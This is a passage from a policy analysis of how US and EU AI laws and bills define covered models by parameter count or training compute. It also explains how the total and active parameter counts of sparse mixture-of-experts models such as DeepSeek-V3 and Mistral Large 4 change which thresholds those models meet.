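Nine months before the executive order, Senator Barry Finegold filed a bill with a lower and clearer minimum. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023), known as S.31, would have regulated any AI model that produces text or other output and has "a capacity of at least one billion parameters". It had no conditions on compute, training method, danger or number of users, so parameter count would have largely determined which models it covered. GPT-3 had 175 times the minimum, and all but one of the European Commission's eight reference models would have met it.

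S.31 defines a parameter as "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of a model. This is much broader than the usual meaning, which covers only values the model learns in training. It would include a setting that a user changes to make the output more or less random. Such settings are too few to affect a count in the billions, but a model also calculates many intermediate values while it runs, and these arguably control its output. If they counted, a model with 900 million learned values could exceed one billion, and its parameter count would vary with the length of the text it was processing. A court would probably have avoided this result by relying on the ordinary technical meaning, but a definition limited to learned values would have prevented the problem.

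A company operating a large enough model would have had to

- keep it from being a tool for discrimination
- add a watermark to its text, or give users another way to check whether the model had produced it
- protect personal data and obtain informed consent before collecting it
- carry out regular risk assessments
- register with the state's attorney general

The registration would have had to include the model's "capacity", the definition's word for parameter count. The bill also used this count to decide which models it covered. The attorney general would have kept a public register of the companies, but the bill does not specify whether the public would have seen each model's capacity.

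The duties do not fit the threshold well. A model with 500 million parameters can produce discriminatory output or help a student plagiarise, and the privacy of people in the training data does not depend on the model's size. A minimum would have spared companies with very small models some paperwork, but a threshold based on the number of users would have matched these harms more closely.

S.31 did not become law. LegiScan's *MA S31* (2023) lists it as dead because a new draft, S.2539, replaced it on 28 December 2023. DataGuidance's *Massachusetts*, a legal news note, describes the new draft as a bill on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

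### The federal transparency bills

Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), or H.R. 6881, on 22 December 2023. Its definition of a foundation model closely follows the one in the executive order. It has the same five conditions, but it lowers the minimum from tens of billions of parameters to one billion and adds the word "generally", so that a foundation model "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000 parameters".

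The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions to the bill's minimum. A model with 900 million parameters could therefore fall within the bill's definition if it met the other conditions, whereas the order's definition excluded any model with too few parameters. In the EU's recital 98, one billion parameters is also a guide rather than a strict limit.

The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to set rules on what companies must disclose about their models. LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) shows no action after the bill was referred to a House committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

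On 26 March 2026 Beyer and Representatives Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced a new version, H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It has the same parameter condition, including the word "generally", but its other tests are quite different.

| | H.R. 6881 (2023) | H.R. 8094 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | generally at least one billion | generally at least one billion |
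| Dangerous abilities | required by the definition | one of four triggers |
| Monthly users | more than 30,000 (trigger) | more than 10 million (trigger) |
| Monthly outputs | more than 100,000 (trigger) | none |
| Monthly downloads | none | more than 10 million (trigger) |
| Training compute | none | more than 10²⁶ operations (trigger) |
| Open-source models | FTC to consider separate rules | exempt if fully open-source |

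In both versions, a company falls under the rules only if it provides a foundation model and meets at least one trigger. In the new bill, the parameter condition adds nothing to the compute trigger, because a dense model with one billion parameters would need almost 17,000 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The condition might matter for the download trigger, because the models people are most likely to download in large numbers are small ones that run on phones and laptops. A company could argue that its 600-million-parameter model is too small to count, but the FTC could answer that the bill only requires foundation models to have at least one billion parameters "generally".

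H.R. 8094 lets the FTC update the thresholds for users, downloads and compute by regulation, but not the parameter figure, so only Congress could change it. The bill also lists monthly outputs among the thresholds the FTC can update, but they are no longer a trigger, and the reference seems to be left over from the 2023 version.

Neither bill lists parameter count among the facts companies would disclose. Both mention the computing power used to train and operate a model, and a description of the size of its training data. A reader could estimate a dense model's parameter count (P) from exact figures for its training compute (C) and number of training tokens (D), using C ≈ 6 · P · D, but the 2026 bill calls for only a "broad description" of the data.

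The sponsors aim to regulate the most influential models while protecting researchers and small companies, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). The bill does this mostly through its triggers. The one-billion-parameter minimum excludes very few of the models that large companies offer, and it does not protect a small company whose model has 8 billion parameters. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes the bill as part of a wider debate over a national standard. AI companies have asked for one set of federal transparency rules instead of a different set in each state.

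### California's SB 1047

The best-known state bills of 2024 and 2025 left out parameter counts. California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of "covered models". An early version set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and an alternative for models with similar expected performance, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*.

The state senate passed the bill on 21 May 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the definition at that stage. The definition covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The second criterion was meant to keep the law up to date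 as developers learned to do more with less compute.

Its coverage of distilled models is less clear. A distilled model might match the benchmark scores of a 2024 model that used 10²⁶ operations. But the text tied expected performance to the amount of computing power, and much of a distilled model's ability comes from the larger model whose outputs it learned from. The state could have argued that the compute was "sufficiently large" for that training method, and a developer could have replied that the compute alone gave no reason to expect such performance.

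After criticism that the bill would hold back innovation, the California State Assembly removed this alternative. In the final version, a model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. Training on that scale already cost more than $100 million, so the cost condition made no immediate difference, but it would have excluded a growing number of models as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure but not the $100 million.

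The final version also covered models created by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Distillation usually produces a separate model instead of adjusting an existing one, so this rule did not address it. A distilled model would have been covered only if its own training met the main test.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive, large-scale models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A parameter minimum would not have resolved that objection, because it would have explicitly excluded small models.

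### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. It requires developers of the most advanced models to be open about their safety practices and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Such a model is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations of compute. The first three conditions are similar to those in the executive order, but SB 53 has no parameter minimum.

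The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. The list does not include compute used to train a different model whose outputs became training data. If a company used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and then distilled it into the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model, only the smaller model's own 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 0.7% of the threshold, would clearly count towards its total.

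In its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the law might miss dangerous models. It wrote that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The legislature thus accepted part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047 but left the solution for later.

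### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act also relies on compute. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Unlike the California texts, it expressly addresses distillation. A smaller model counts as a frontier model if its developer distilled it from a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on the compute.

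This rule depends on a model's origin and training cost, not its parameter count, but it would still miss some capable models. For one of its reference models, the European Commission assumes chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second, running at half that speed. On those assumptions, the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1.3 million chip-hours to train. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is about $2.7 million, which is below the rule's $5 million threshold. Under the same assumptions, $5 million pays for about 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule reaches models trained with roughly a seventieth of the compute in the main test.

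Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The June version is therefore not the final wording. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The position in December 2026

SB 53 is the only one of these measures in force in December 2026. H.R. 8094, the current federal bill that uses a parameter count, will lapse unless Congress passes it before the present session ends in early January 2027.

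A more ambitious federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no parameter test. The text, by Representative Jay Obernolte and dated 22 July 2026, defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 53. Its heaviest duties depend on a company's finances. For example, a "very large frontier developer" has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, both over three years. The text mentions parameters only as values, not as a count, in a definition of model weights that supports rules against theft.

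Under Obernolte's text, a Commerce Department official could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Raising it would keep the law from covering ordinary models as they are trained with more compute. Officials would need new legislation to cover a small but dangerous model, a problem the executive order's parameter minimum might also have caused.

The hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP shows how much the texts differ.

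| Text | Parameter minimum | Compute test (operations) | Would it cover the model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | tens of billions, in the definition | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | no | revoked |
| Massachusetts S.31 | one billion | none | yes | dead |
| H.R. 6881 | generally one billion | none | yes, with enough users or outputs | lapsed |
| H.R. 8094 | generally one billion | 10²⁶, one of four triggers | yes, because of its dangerous abilities, unless fully open-source | not law |
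| SB 1047, May 2024 | none | 10²⁶, or similar expected performance | arguable, if it performed well enough overall | replaced by final version |
| SB 1047, final | none | 10²⁶ and $100 million | no | vetoed |
| SB 53 | none | 10²⁶ | no | in force |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | none | 10²⁶ and $100 million, or distillation costing over $5 million | only if its training cost over $5 million | amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
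| FRONTIER Act | none | 10²⁶ | no | proposal |

Only the three bills with a one-billion-parameter minimum would clearly cover this model, but all three would still apply to it without that minimum. S.31 has hardly any other conditions, and the model meets the two federal bills' tests for use or danger.

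## Sparse models and the question of which parameters to count

A sparse model's total parameter count can be 18 or more times its active count. The EU's documentation form calls for the total, but Recital 98 and Annex XIII of the AI Act do not specify which count to use, and neither did the US definitions. For some models, the choice of count determines whether they meet a legal minimum. It also affects estimates of training compute based on parameter count, because using the total can put the estimate well above a threshold that the actual compute did not reach.

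### How a mixture-of-experts layer routes a token

In a sparse model, a small component called the router chooses which experts process each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a well-documented example. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) sets out what happens next:

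1. The router compares the token's numbers with a learned list for each expert. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the experts with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V3 selects eight.
3. It divides each selected expert's score by the sum of the selected scores, which gives shares that add up to 1.
4. Each selected expert processes the token, and the layer multiplies the expert's output by its share.
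5. The layer adds together these results, the outputs of any shared experts (which process every token) and the token's original numbers.

Suppose a layer has four experts, and its router selects the two with the highest scores for each token. If the experts' scores for a token are 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the router selects the first and third. Their scores add up to 1.5, so their shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The second and fourth experts are not used for this token.

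A router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which wastes the rest. To prevent this, DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score when selecting experts. After every training step, the system lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. If the first expert's correction fell to −0.7, its corrected score would be 0.2, and the router would select the second and third experts instead. Their shares would still depend on their original scores, so they would be one third and two thirds.

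The router selects experts separately for every token in every layer. Over a long text it will probably use most of the experts, and nobody knows in advance which ones it will select for the next token, so the computer has to store them all. Storage therefore depends on total parameters, while the arithmetic for one token depends on active parameters.

A developer can increase a sparse model's total parameter count with almost no change to its active count. If the sparse version of the textbook model had 16 experts per layer instead of eight, still using two for each token, its total would rise from 108 billion parameters to about 211 billion. Its active count would stay at 30 billion, apart from about two million extra parameters in the router.

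*DeepSeekMoE* (2024), an earlier paper on DeepSeek's design, compares two test models that each had 1.89 billion parameters in their experts. One model used all of these parameters to process each token, while the other used only 0.24 billion. The experts took up the same amount of storage in both models, but required about eight times as much computation per token in the first.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

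DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also from 2024, is a good comparison because it had a similar amount of training data (15.6 trillion tokens) but is dense. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, but their developers published unusually full accounts of them.

The formula C ≈ 6 · P · D, with active parameters as P, gives

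DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Llama result matches the training compute reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 has two thirds more parameters than the Llama model but took less than a tenth of the compute to train.

With DeepSeek-V3's total parameters, the formula gives a very different answer:

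6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Estimating DeepSeek-V3's training compute from its total parameters instead of its active parameters gives a figure 18 times too high. That figure would put the model above Llama and at six times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its actual training compute was about a third of the threshold.

DeepSeek's record of its chip use confirms that the higher figure is wrong. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for the H100. DeepSeek did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Even if every chip had run at the doubled peak for the whole time, the total would have been

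2,664,000 × 3,600 × 1.978 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The chips could not have performed 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate from active parameters requires them to have run at about 17% of the doubled peak speed, which is plausible. Later training stages took less than 5% of all chip-hours, so they do not change this conclusion.

A provider could make this mistake by overlooking that the European Commission offers the formula only for some dense models. For other models, the Commission's guidelines give a more general formula, which multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. Idle experts perform no operations, so this formula in effect counts only active parameters, although they are not a term in it.

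Researchers commonly use active parameters to estimate the compute of sparse models, as *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, does for open models. One of these, Trinity Large, would wrongly appear to exceed the EU threshold if someone counted all its parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP from active parameters | FLOP from total parameters |
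|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

### Open-weight models of 2026

The largest open-weight models have since grown past a trillion parameters. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement. Moonshot said the model outperformed every other model except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (杨, 2026, *月之暗面开源 Kimi K3 模型，2.8 万亿参数*). Each token uses 16 of its 896 routed experts, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*.

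That is one expert in 56, and 2.8 trillion divided by 56 is 50 billion. The active count must be higher, because attention and some other parts of the model process every token. Calculating it also requires knowing how many parameters those parts contain.

Mistral, a French company, launched Mistral Large 4 in October. It has one trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, its training would have needed

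10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

Using total parameters would give a figure of only 1.7 trillion tokens. Two of the small models on the Commission's reference list used 36 trillion tokens, so Mistral Large 4 could plausibly be above or below the threshold.

The hardware gives a better estimate of the training compute. Franzen reports that Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months. If they ran for 60 days, each chip would have had to average 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the total to reach 10²⁵. That is less than half the peak speed of the H100, an older and slower chip, so the model probably exceeded the threshold. Mistral also trained it for three more weeks before releasing the weights in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

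### Models on both sides of a minimum

Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, shows how the choice of count can decide whether a model meets a legal definition. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) lists 119 billion total parameters and 6.5 billion active ones. Under the Biden administration's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which was no longer in force by then, the model would have easily met the minimum of "tens of billions" of parameters, but only if total parameters were counted.

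| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Minimum | Meets it on total? | Meets it on active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 10 billion (NTIA's reading of "tens of billions") | yes | no |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 10 billion | yes | yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 20 billion (the literal reading) | yes | no |
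| DeepSeekMoE's 2-billion-parameter model | 2.0 billion | about 0.35 billion | one billion | yes | no |

*Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives the figures for Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in 2023. NTIA did not specify which parameter count it used for this model, but either count gives the same result under NTIA's interpretation of the minimum.

The wording of the US texts favours counting total parameters. The executive order and the two federal bills refer to a model that "contains" a number of parameters, and a model contains its inactive experts as well as its active ones. The Massachusetts bill refers to a model's "capacity", which also fits the total better. Recital 98 of the AI Act is worded less specifically, covering models "with" at least a billion parameters, but a court would probably use the total there too.

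The Commission's guidelines have moved the EU's test towards active parameters, because they use training compute, which for a sparse model depends on the active count. A dense model with two billion parameters reaches the guidelines' threshold of 10²³ FLOP at 8.3 trillion tokens, but DeepSeekMoE's model of the same total size would need about 48 trillion. DeepSeek trained this research model on only 100 billion tokens, so it would not have qualified under any reading of the test. The Commission does not mention this effect when explaining the threshold, and it treats as dense all the language models on its reference list whose training compute it calculated by formula.

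A model's name is not a reliable guide to its total or active parameter count. "Mixtral 8x7B" suggests 56 billion parameters, but the total is lower because the eight experts share the rest of the model. If two experts process each token, the published counts imply about 5.6 billion parameters per expert and just under two billion shared parameters. One expert and the shared parameters together come to roughly seven billion, but multiplying that by eight counts the shared parameters eight times. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is also sparse, and its name gives only the approximate total. The name of IBM's Granite 1B-A400M gives both counts, about one billion in total and 400 million active, so whether it meets a one-billion minimum also depends on which count is used.

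Even the active count can vary with the counting method. *Mistral Small 4*, a set of personal notes on the web, gives the model of that name 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion with the vocabulary tables. The model looks up only one row of the first table to turn a token into numbers, but multiplies through the whole second table to choose the next token. There is therefore a technical reason to leave out the first table, since almost none of it is active in the strict sense. Both figures are below 10 billion, but a rule that set a minimum of 7 billion active parameters would have to specify which tables to count.

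### Other difficulties in counting

Dense models also raise counting problems, because some models, dense or sparse, come with modules that developers use mainly in training. DeepSeek-V3 was trained to predict tokens beyond the next one, using extra modules that each contain a full transformer layer and one additional table of weights. After training, a user can delete these modules without affecting the main model, or keep them to generate text faster.

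A module of this kind would add about 300 million parameters, or 1.7%, to the 17-billion-parameter textbook model. That matters only for a model very close to a threshold, but it means that two people who run the same release could correctly report different totals.

DeepSeek's extra modules also share the main model's vocabulary tables. In the textbook model, counting the tables again for the module would add 262 million parameters that do not exist as separate values. It makes sense to count shared weights once in the parameter total, but a compute estimate should include them every time the model uses them, because each use requires new operations.

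The same rule applies to duplicates. DeepSeek's training system kept two copies of the model's parameters to keep its chips busy, and stored a running average of them in ordinary memory. Neither the extra copy nor the average made the model larger, but a definition based on the number of values stored during training would count both.

Add-on adapters raise the question of what counts as the model. An adapter is a small set of new weights that a company trains to adjust an existing model without changing its original weights. In one common method, low-rank adaptation, the developer adds two thin tables of weights beside a large one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 values, a typical pair might be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which adds 131,072 parameters to the table's 16.8 million. Doing this for the four attention tables in each of the textbook model's 64 layers adds about 34 million parameters,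 or 0.2%.

A company that distributes only the adapter releases far fewer than one billion parameters, but nobody can use the adapter without the other 17 billion. A law that counted only the adapter's parameters would not cover the capable model that the two form together. The developer can also multiply each pair of thin tables together and add the result to the original table, which removes the 34 million extra parameters from the count without changing how the model behaves.

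Developers can combine whole models in a similar way. Averaging the weights of two models of the same design produces a model with the same number of parameters as each of them. DeepSeek had released six models with the V3 architecture by the time of *Assembly of Experts*, a paper on building new models from existing ones. They included two reasoning models and one for formal mathematical proofs, all with 671 billion parameters. An average of two of them would also have 671 billion, and that number would not reflect the training behind it. For the systemic-risk threshold, by contrast, the European Commission expects the provider to include the compute used to train all the weights it combined.

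Reducing numerical precision reduces the memory a model needs but not its parameter count. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* (2024) page lists a dense model with 123 billion parameters, which needs about 297 gigabytes of chip memory with 16-bit numbers and 75 gigabytes with 4-bit numbers. The Commission likewise ignores precision when measuring compute and counts every operation equally.

Officials who count an open-weight model's parameters themselves can undercount them if the weights are stored as 4-bit values. Software often packs two of these values into one byte, so counting each byte as one parameter would give only half the true number.

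Some developers also advertise an "effective" size. Google's Gemma 3n, a family of models for phones and laptops, has versions named E2B and E4B, where the E stands for "effective". The E2B version has about five billion parameters, but a device can keep many of them outside its fastest memory, so the model needs about as much of that memory as an ordinary two-billion-parameter model. The label is useful to someone choosing a model for a phone, but a legal definition based on effective size would let each developer decide which of its parameters count.

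### The EU's 400-billion-parameter competition

The EU has also used a minimum parameter count to choose which AI project to support. In February 2026 the Commission and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The winner would train an open model using up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year.

The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) invited proposals for models with a "computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters" and encouraged mixture-of-experts designs. EuroHPC JU (2026) repeated the phrase three days later. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026) put the requirement more simply, as a "minimum of 400 billion parameters". None of these announcements specifies whether the figure refers to total or active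 parameters. They leave the detailed rules to a Guide for Applicants.

The announcements allow at least three readings. The simplest is that the model needs 400 billion total parameters. But "computational capacity" could refer to the computation a model performs for each token, in which case active parameters would count. "Equivalent to" could also mean that a sparse model should perform as well as a dense one with 400 billion parameters, although the announcements give no method for comparing them.

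The first reading is the most likely. A sparse model with 400 billion active parameters would need about eight times as much computation per token as Mistral Large 4, and a competition for efficient designs would be unlikely to require that. The European Commission also dropped the ambiguous phrase when it announced the winner in June. *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) gives the requirement as a model with "more than 400 billion parameters", a scale that the Commission associates with the most advanced systems.

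On that reading, the minimum does little to determine how ambitious the project must be. Llama 3.1 405B and a sparse model slightly larger than Trinity Large would both meet it, but Llama took about 29 times as much compute to train as Trinity did. The small change in wording from "at least" to "more than" could also matter, because it would exclude a model with exactly 400 billion parameters.

Applicants also had to have developed models with more than 100 billion parameters, and Cineca's notice again does not specify whether this means total or active parameters. A company whose largest model resembled Mistral Small 4 would have met this requirement only if Cineca counted total parameters.

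An earlier EU competition had a tighter rule. According to the European Commission's *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing*, entrants had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters from scratch and follow the best available scaling laws for compute and data. The rule therefore implied an approximate minimum for compute and data as well as size. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio developers usually take from the Chinchilla study, a dense model of the minimum size would need 600 billion tokens and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

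EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won the 2026 competition. Domyn (2026) also describes the requirement as a system with more than 400 billion parameters, without giving an active count. The ambiguity is less serious here than in a regulation, because the organisers chose a single winner and could compare the proposals in full, and a company that misread the minimum risked losing a prize rather than being fined.

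### Choosing a count for a legal text

Total parameter count is the better measure for rules about possessing a model. It largely determines how much storage the model needs, what hardware can hold it and how much data a thief would have to copy. It is also easier to check, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters without knowing how the model runs. Its main weakness is that developers can add experts without adding much computation per token, so a threshold based on the total covers some sparse models that took less compute to train than dense models below the threshold.

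The active parameter count is better suited to rules about running costs or energy use per token, and it gives a reasonable estimate of training compute when the number of tokens is known. But the count depends partly on how many experts the model uses for each token, which an operator can change after training, although the quality of the output may suffer. The textbook model with eight experts per layer has 17 billion active parameters with one expert per token, 30 billion with two and 43 billion with three.

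Ranking models by active parameters can also produce an odd order. A threshold of 50 billion active parameters would include Meta's original Llama, a 65-billion-parameter model from 2023, but exclude Mistral Large 4, which has 49 billion. Yet *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral's model led in early coding and vision benchmarks.

Applying a single threshold to both total and active parameters has the same effect as applying it to just one of them, because a model's active count can never exceed its total. A law that covers models with at least 10 billion parameters on either count covers the same models as a test of total parameters alone. A law that requires at least 10 billion on both counts is equivalent to a test of active parameters alone.

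A law could set different thresholds for total and active parameters, such as 100 billion total and 10 billion active, and cover only models that meet both. Mistral Large 4 would meet both, Mistral Small 4 would fail the second, and the original Llama would fail the first. The drafter would have to justify two numbers instead of one, and it is unclear what danger begins at either.

Reporting both counts in documentation makes much more sense than reporting only one. It takes a provider almost no extra work, and some companies already do it. *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), from Mistral AI, lists 41 billion active and 675 billion total parameters for Mistral Large 3. With both numbers, an official could estimate storage from the total and compute from the active count. An official who had only DeepSeek-V3's total and its number of training tokens might overestimate its compute by a factor of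 18.

A law about the scale of training can set a compute threshold directly, so it needs neither the total nor the active parameter count. A rule about whether a model fits on particular hardware could also avoid both counts by using gigabytes. But gigabytes are a poor basis for a lasting classification, because a developer can cut a model's size by three quarters by lowering its precision.

A drafter who still wants a parameter test could define the total as the number of distinct learned values the model needs to run as the provider supplies it, regardless of numerical precision. The total would include the vocabulary tables and any adapter supplied with the model, count shared weights once and exclude modules that a user can delete. Active parameters could then be the largest number of those values that the model uses for any one token at the provider's recommended settings, counting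 both vocabulary tables in full for simplicity.

These definitions would settle most questions about how to count parameters. A provider could still supply a slightly smaller version of a model to stay below a minimum, and the definitions would not justify a minimum of one billion, 10 billion or any other number.

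## Why most legislators chose training compute

Legislators who want to single out the most advanced AI models have mostly set thresholds in training compute. Compute reflects both a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, so it is a better guide to capability than size alone. It is also harder to manipulate. Some other arguments for compute, such as developers' ability to estimate it before training, apply at least as well to parameter count.

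In this table of the main texts, only the Massachusetts bill, which never passed, would have made parameter count the main test of coverage.

| Text | Parameter figure | Job of the parameter count | Does the count decide anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | one billion | guide to which models are general-purpose | not by itself, and the Commission now uses 10²³ FLOP |
| EU AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | none | fact that providers must document | no, the duty is the same at any size |
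| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | none | one of seven criteria for designating systemic-risk models | not by itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | none | none | no, the presumption depends on 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | tens of billions | condition in a definition | almost never, because reporting depended on compute |
| Massachusetts S.31 (dead) | one billion | main test of coverage | yes |
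| H.R. 6881 (lapsed) and H.R. 8094 (not law) | generally one billion | condition in a definition | rarely, because a model must also meet another trigger |
| California SB 53 (in force) | none | none | no, the test is 10²⁶ operations |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | none | none | no, the test is mainly compute |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | none | none | no, the test is 10²⁶ operations |

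### Who gave which reasons

The European Commission explains in paragraph 16 of its guidelines why it chose training compute for the general-purpose model threshold, which is 10²³ FLOP. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure, so the law can set one threshold instead of two. The Commission also considers this figure reasonably easy for providers to estimate. It admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do and is still looking for other criteria that small companies could check easily.

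The preamble to the AI Act gives the reasons for the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111 treats compute as a relevant measure for identifying high-impact capabilities. According to recital 112, providers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

Neither recital explains why the figure is 10²⁵. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* offers an explanation for the US figure. The most capable models of the time had used at most 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would apply to models whose abilities nobody had yet seen. The figure later appeared in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, whose drafters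 may have copied it.

Most of the detailed arguments come from researchers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give six reasons for using compute and compare it with ten other measures. Their ratings in this comparison are judgements, which they describe as a first pass.

| Feature | Parameter count | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | low to medium | medium | medium to high |
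| Ease of measurement | high | high | medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | medium | high | low to medium |
| Measurable before development | yes | yes | no |
| Outsiders can verify it | high | high | medium |
| Correlation with cost | medium to high | high | medium to high |

Parameter count is as good a criterion as training compute on ease of measurement, timing and verification, but compute is better on risk, circumvention and cost.

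### Size and data in one number

The strongest argument against a parameter threshold is the Commission's own, that a model's size does not show how much data the developer used. On the Commission's reference list, a model with 0.6 billion parameters needed more compute than one with 3.8 billion because it was trained on more data.

A law could deal with this with separate minimums for size and data, but it would then treat similar training efforts differently. Suppose the minimums were one billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. A model that just met both would take about 10²³ FLOP to train. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, yet the law wouldn't cover it because it used too little data. A compute threshold avoids this because more of one input can make up for less of the other.

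Combining parameter count and the amount of training data into one compute figure also loses information. Heim and Koessler think the loss is small because they expect developers to choose the best ratio of parameters to data for their budget, in which case the parameter count could be inferred from compute. The Commission's reference models don't fit this assumption. Their developers used between 868 and 60,000 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla study is usually taken to show that about 20 is best. With 10²³ FLOP, a developer could train a dense model with about 29 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or one with about 530 million at 60,000.

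Developers have good reason to depart from the ratio of training data to parameters that makes training cheapest, because a smaller model costs less to run. A regulator who knows only a model's training compute therefore cannot work out its size, and anyone who needs that figure still has to ask for it.

### Estimates before training

A regulator that wants a developer to take precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, needs a measure that is available early. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is such a measure because companies plan expensive training runs carefully.

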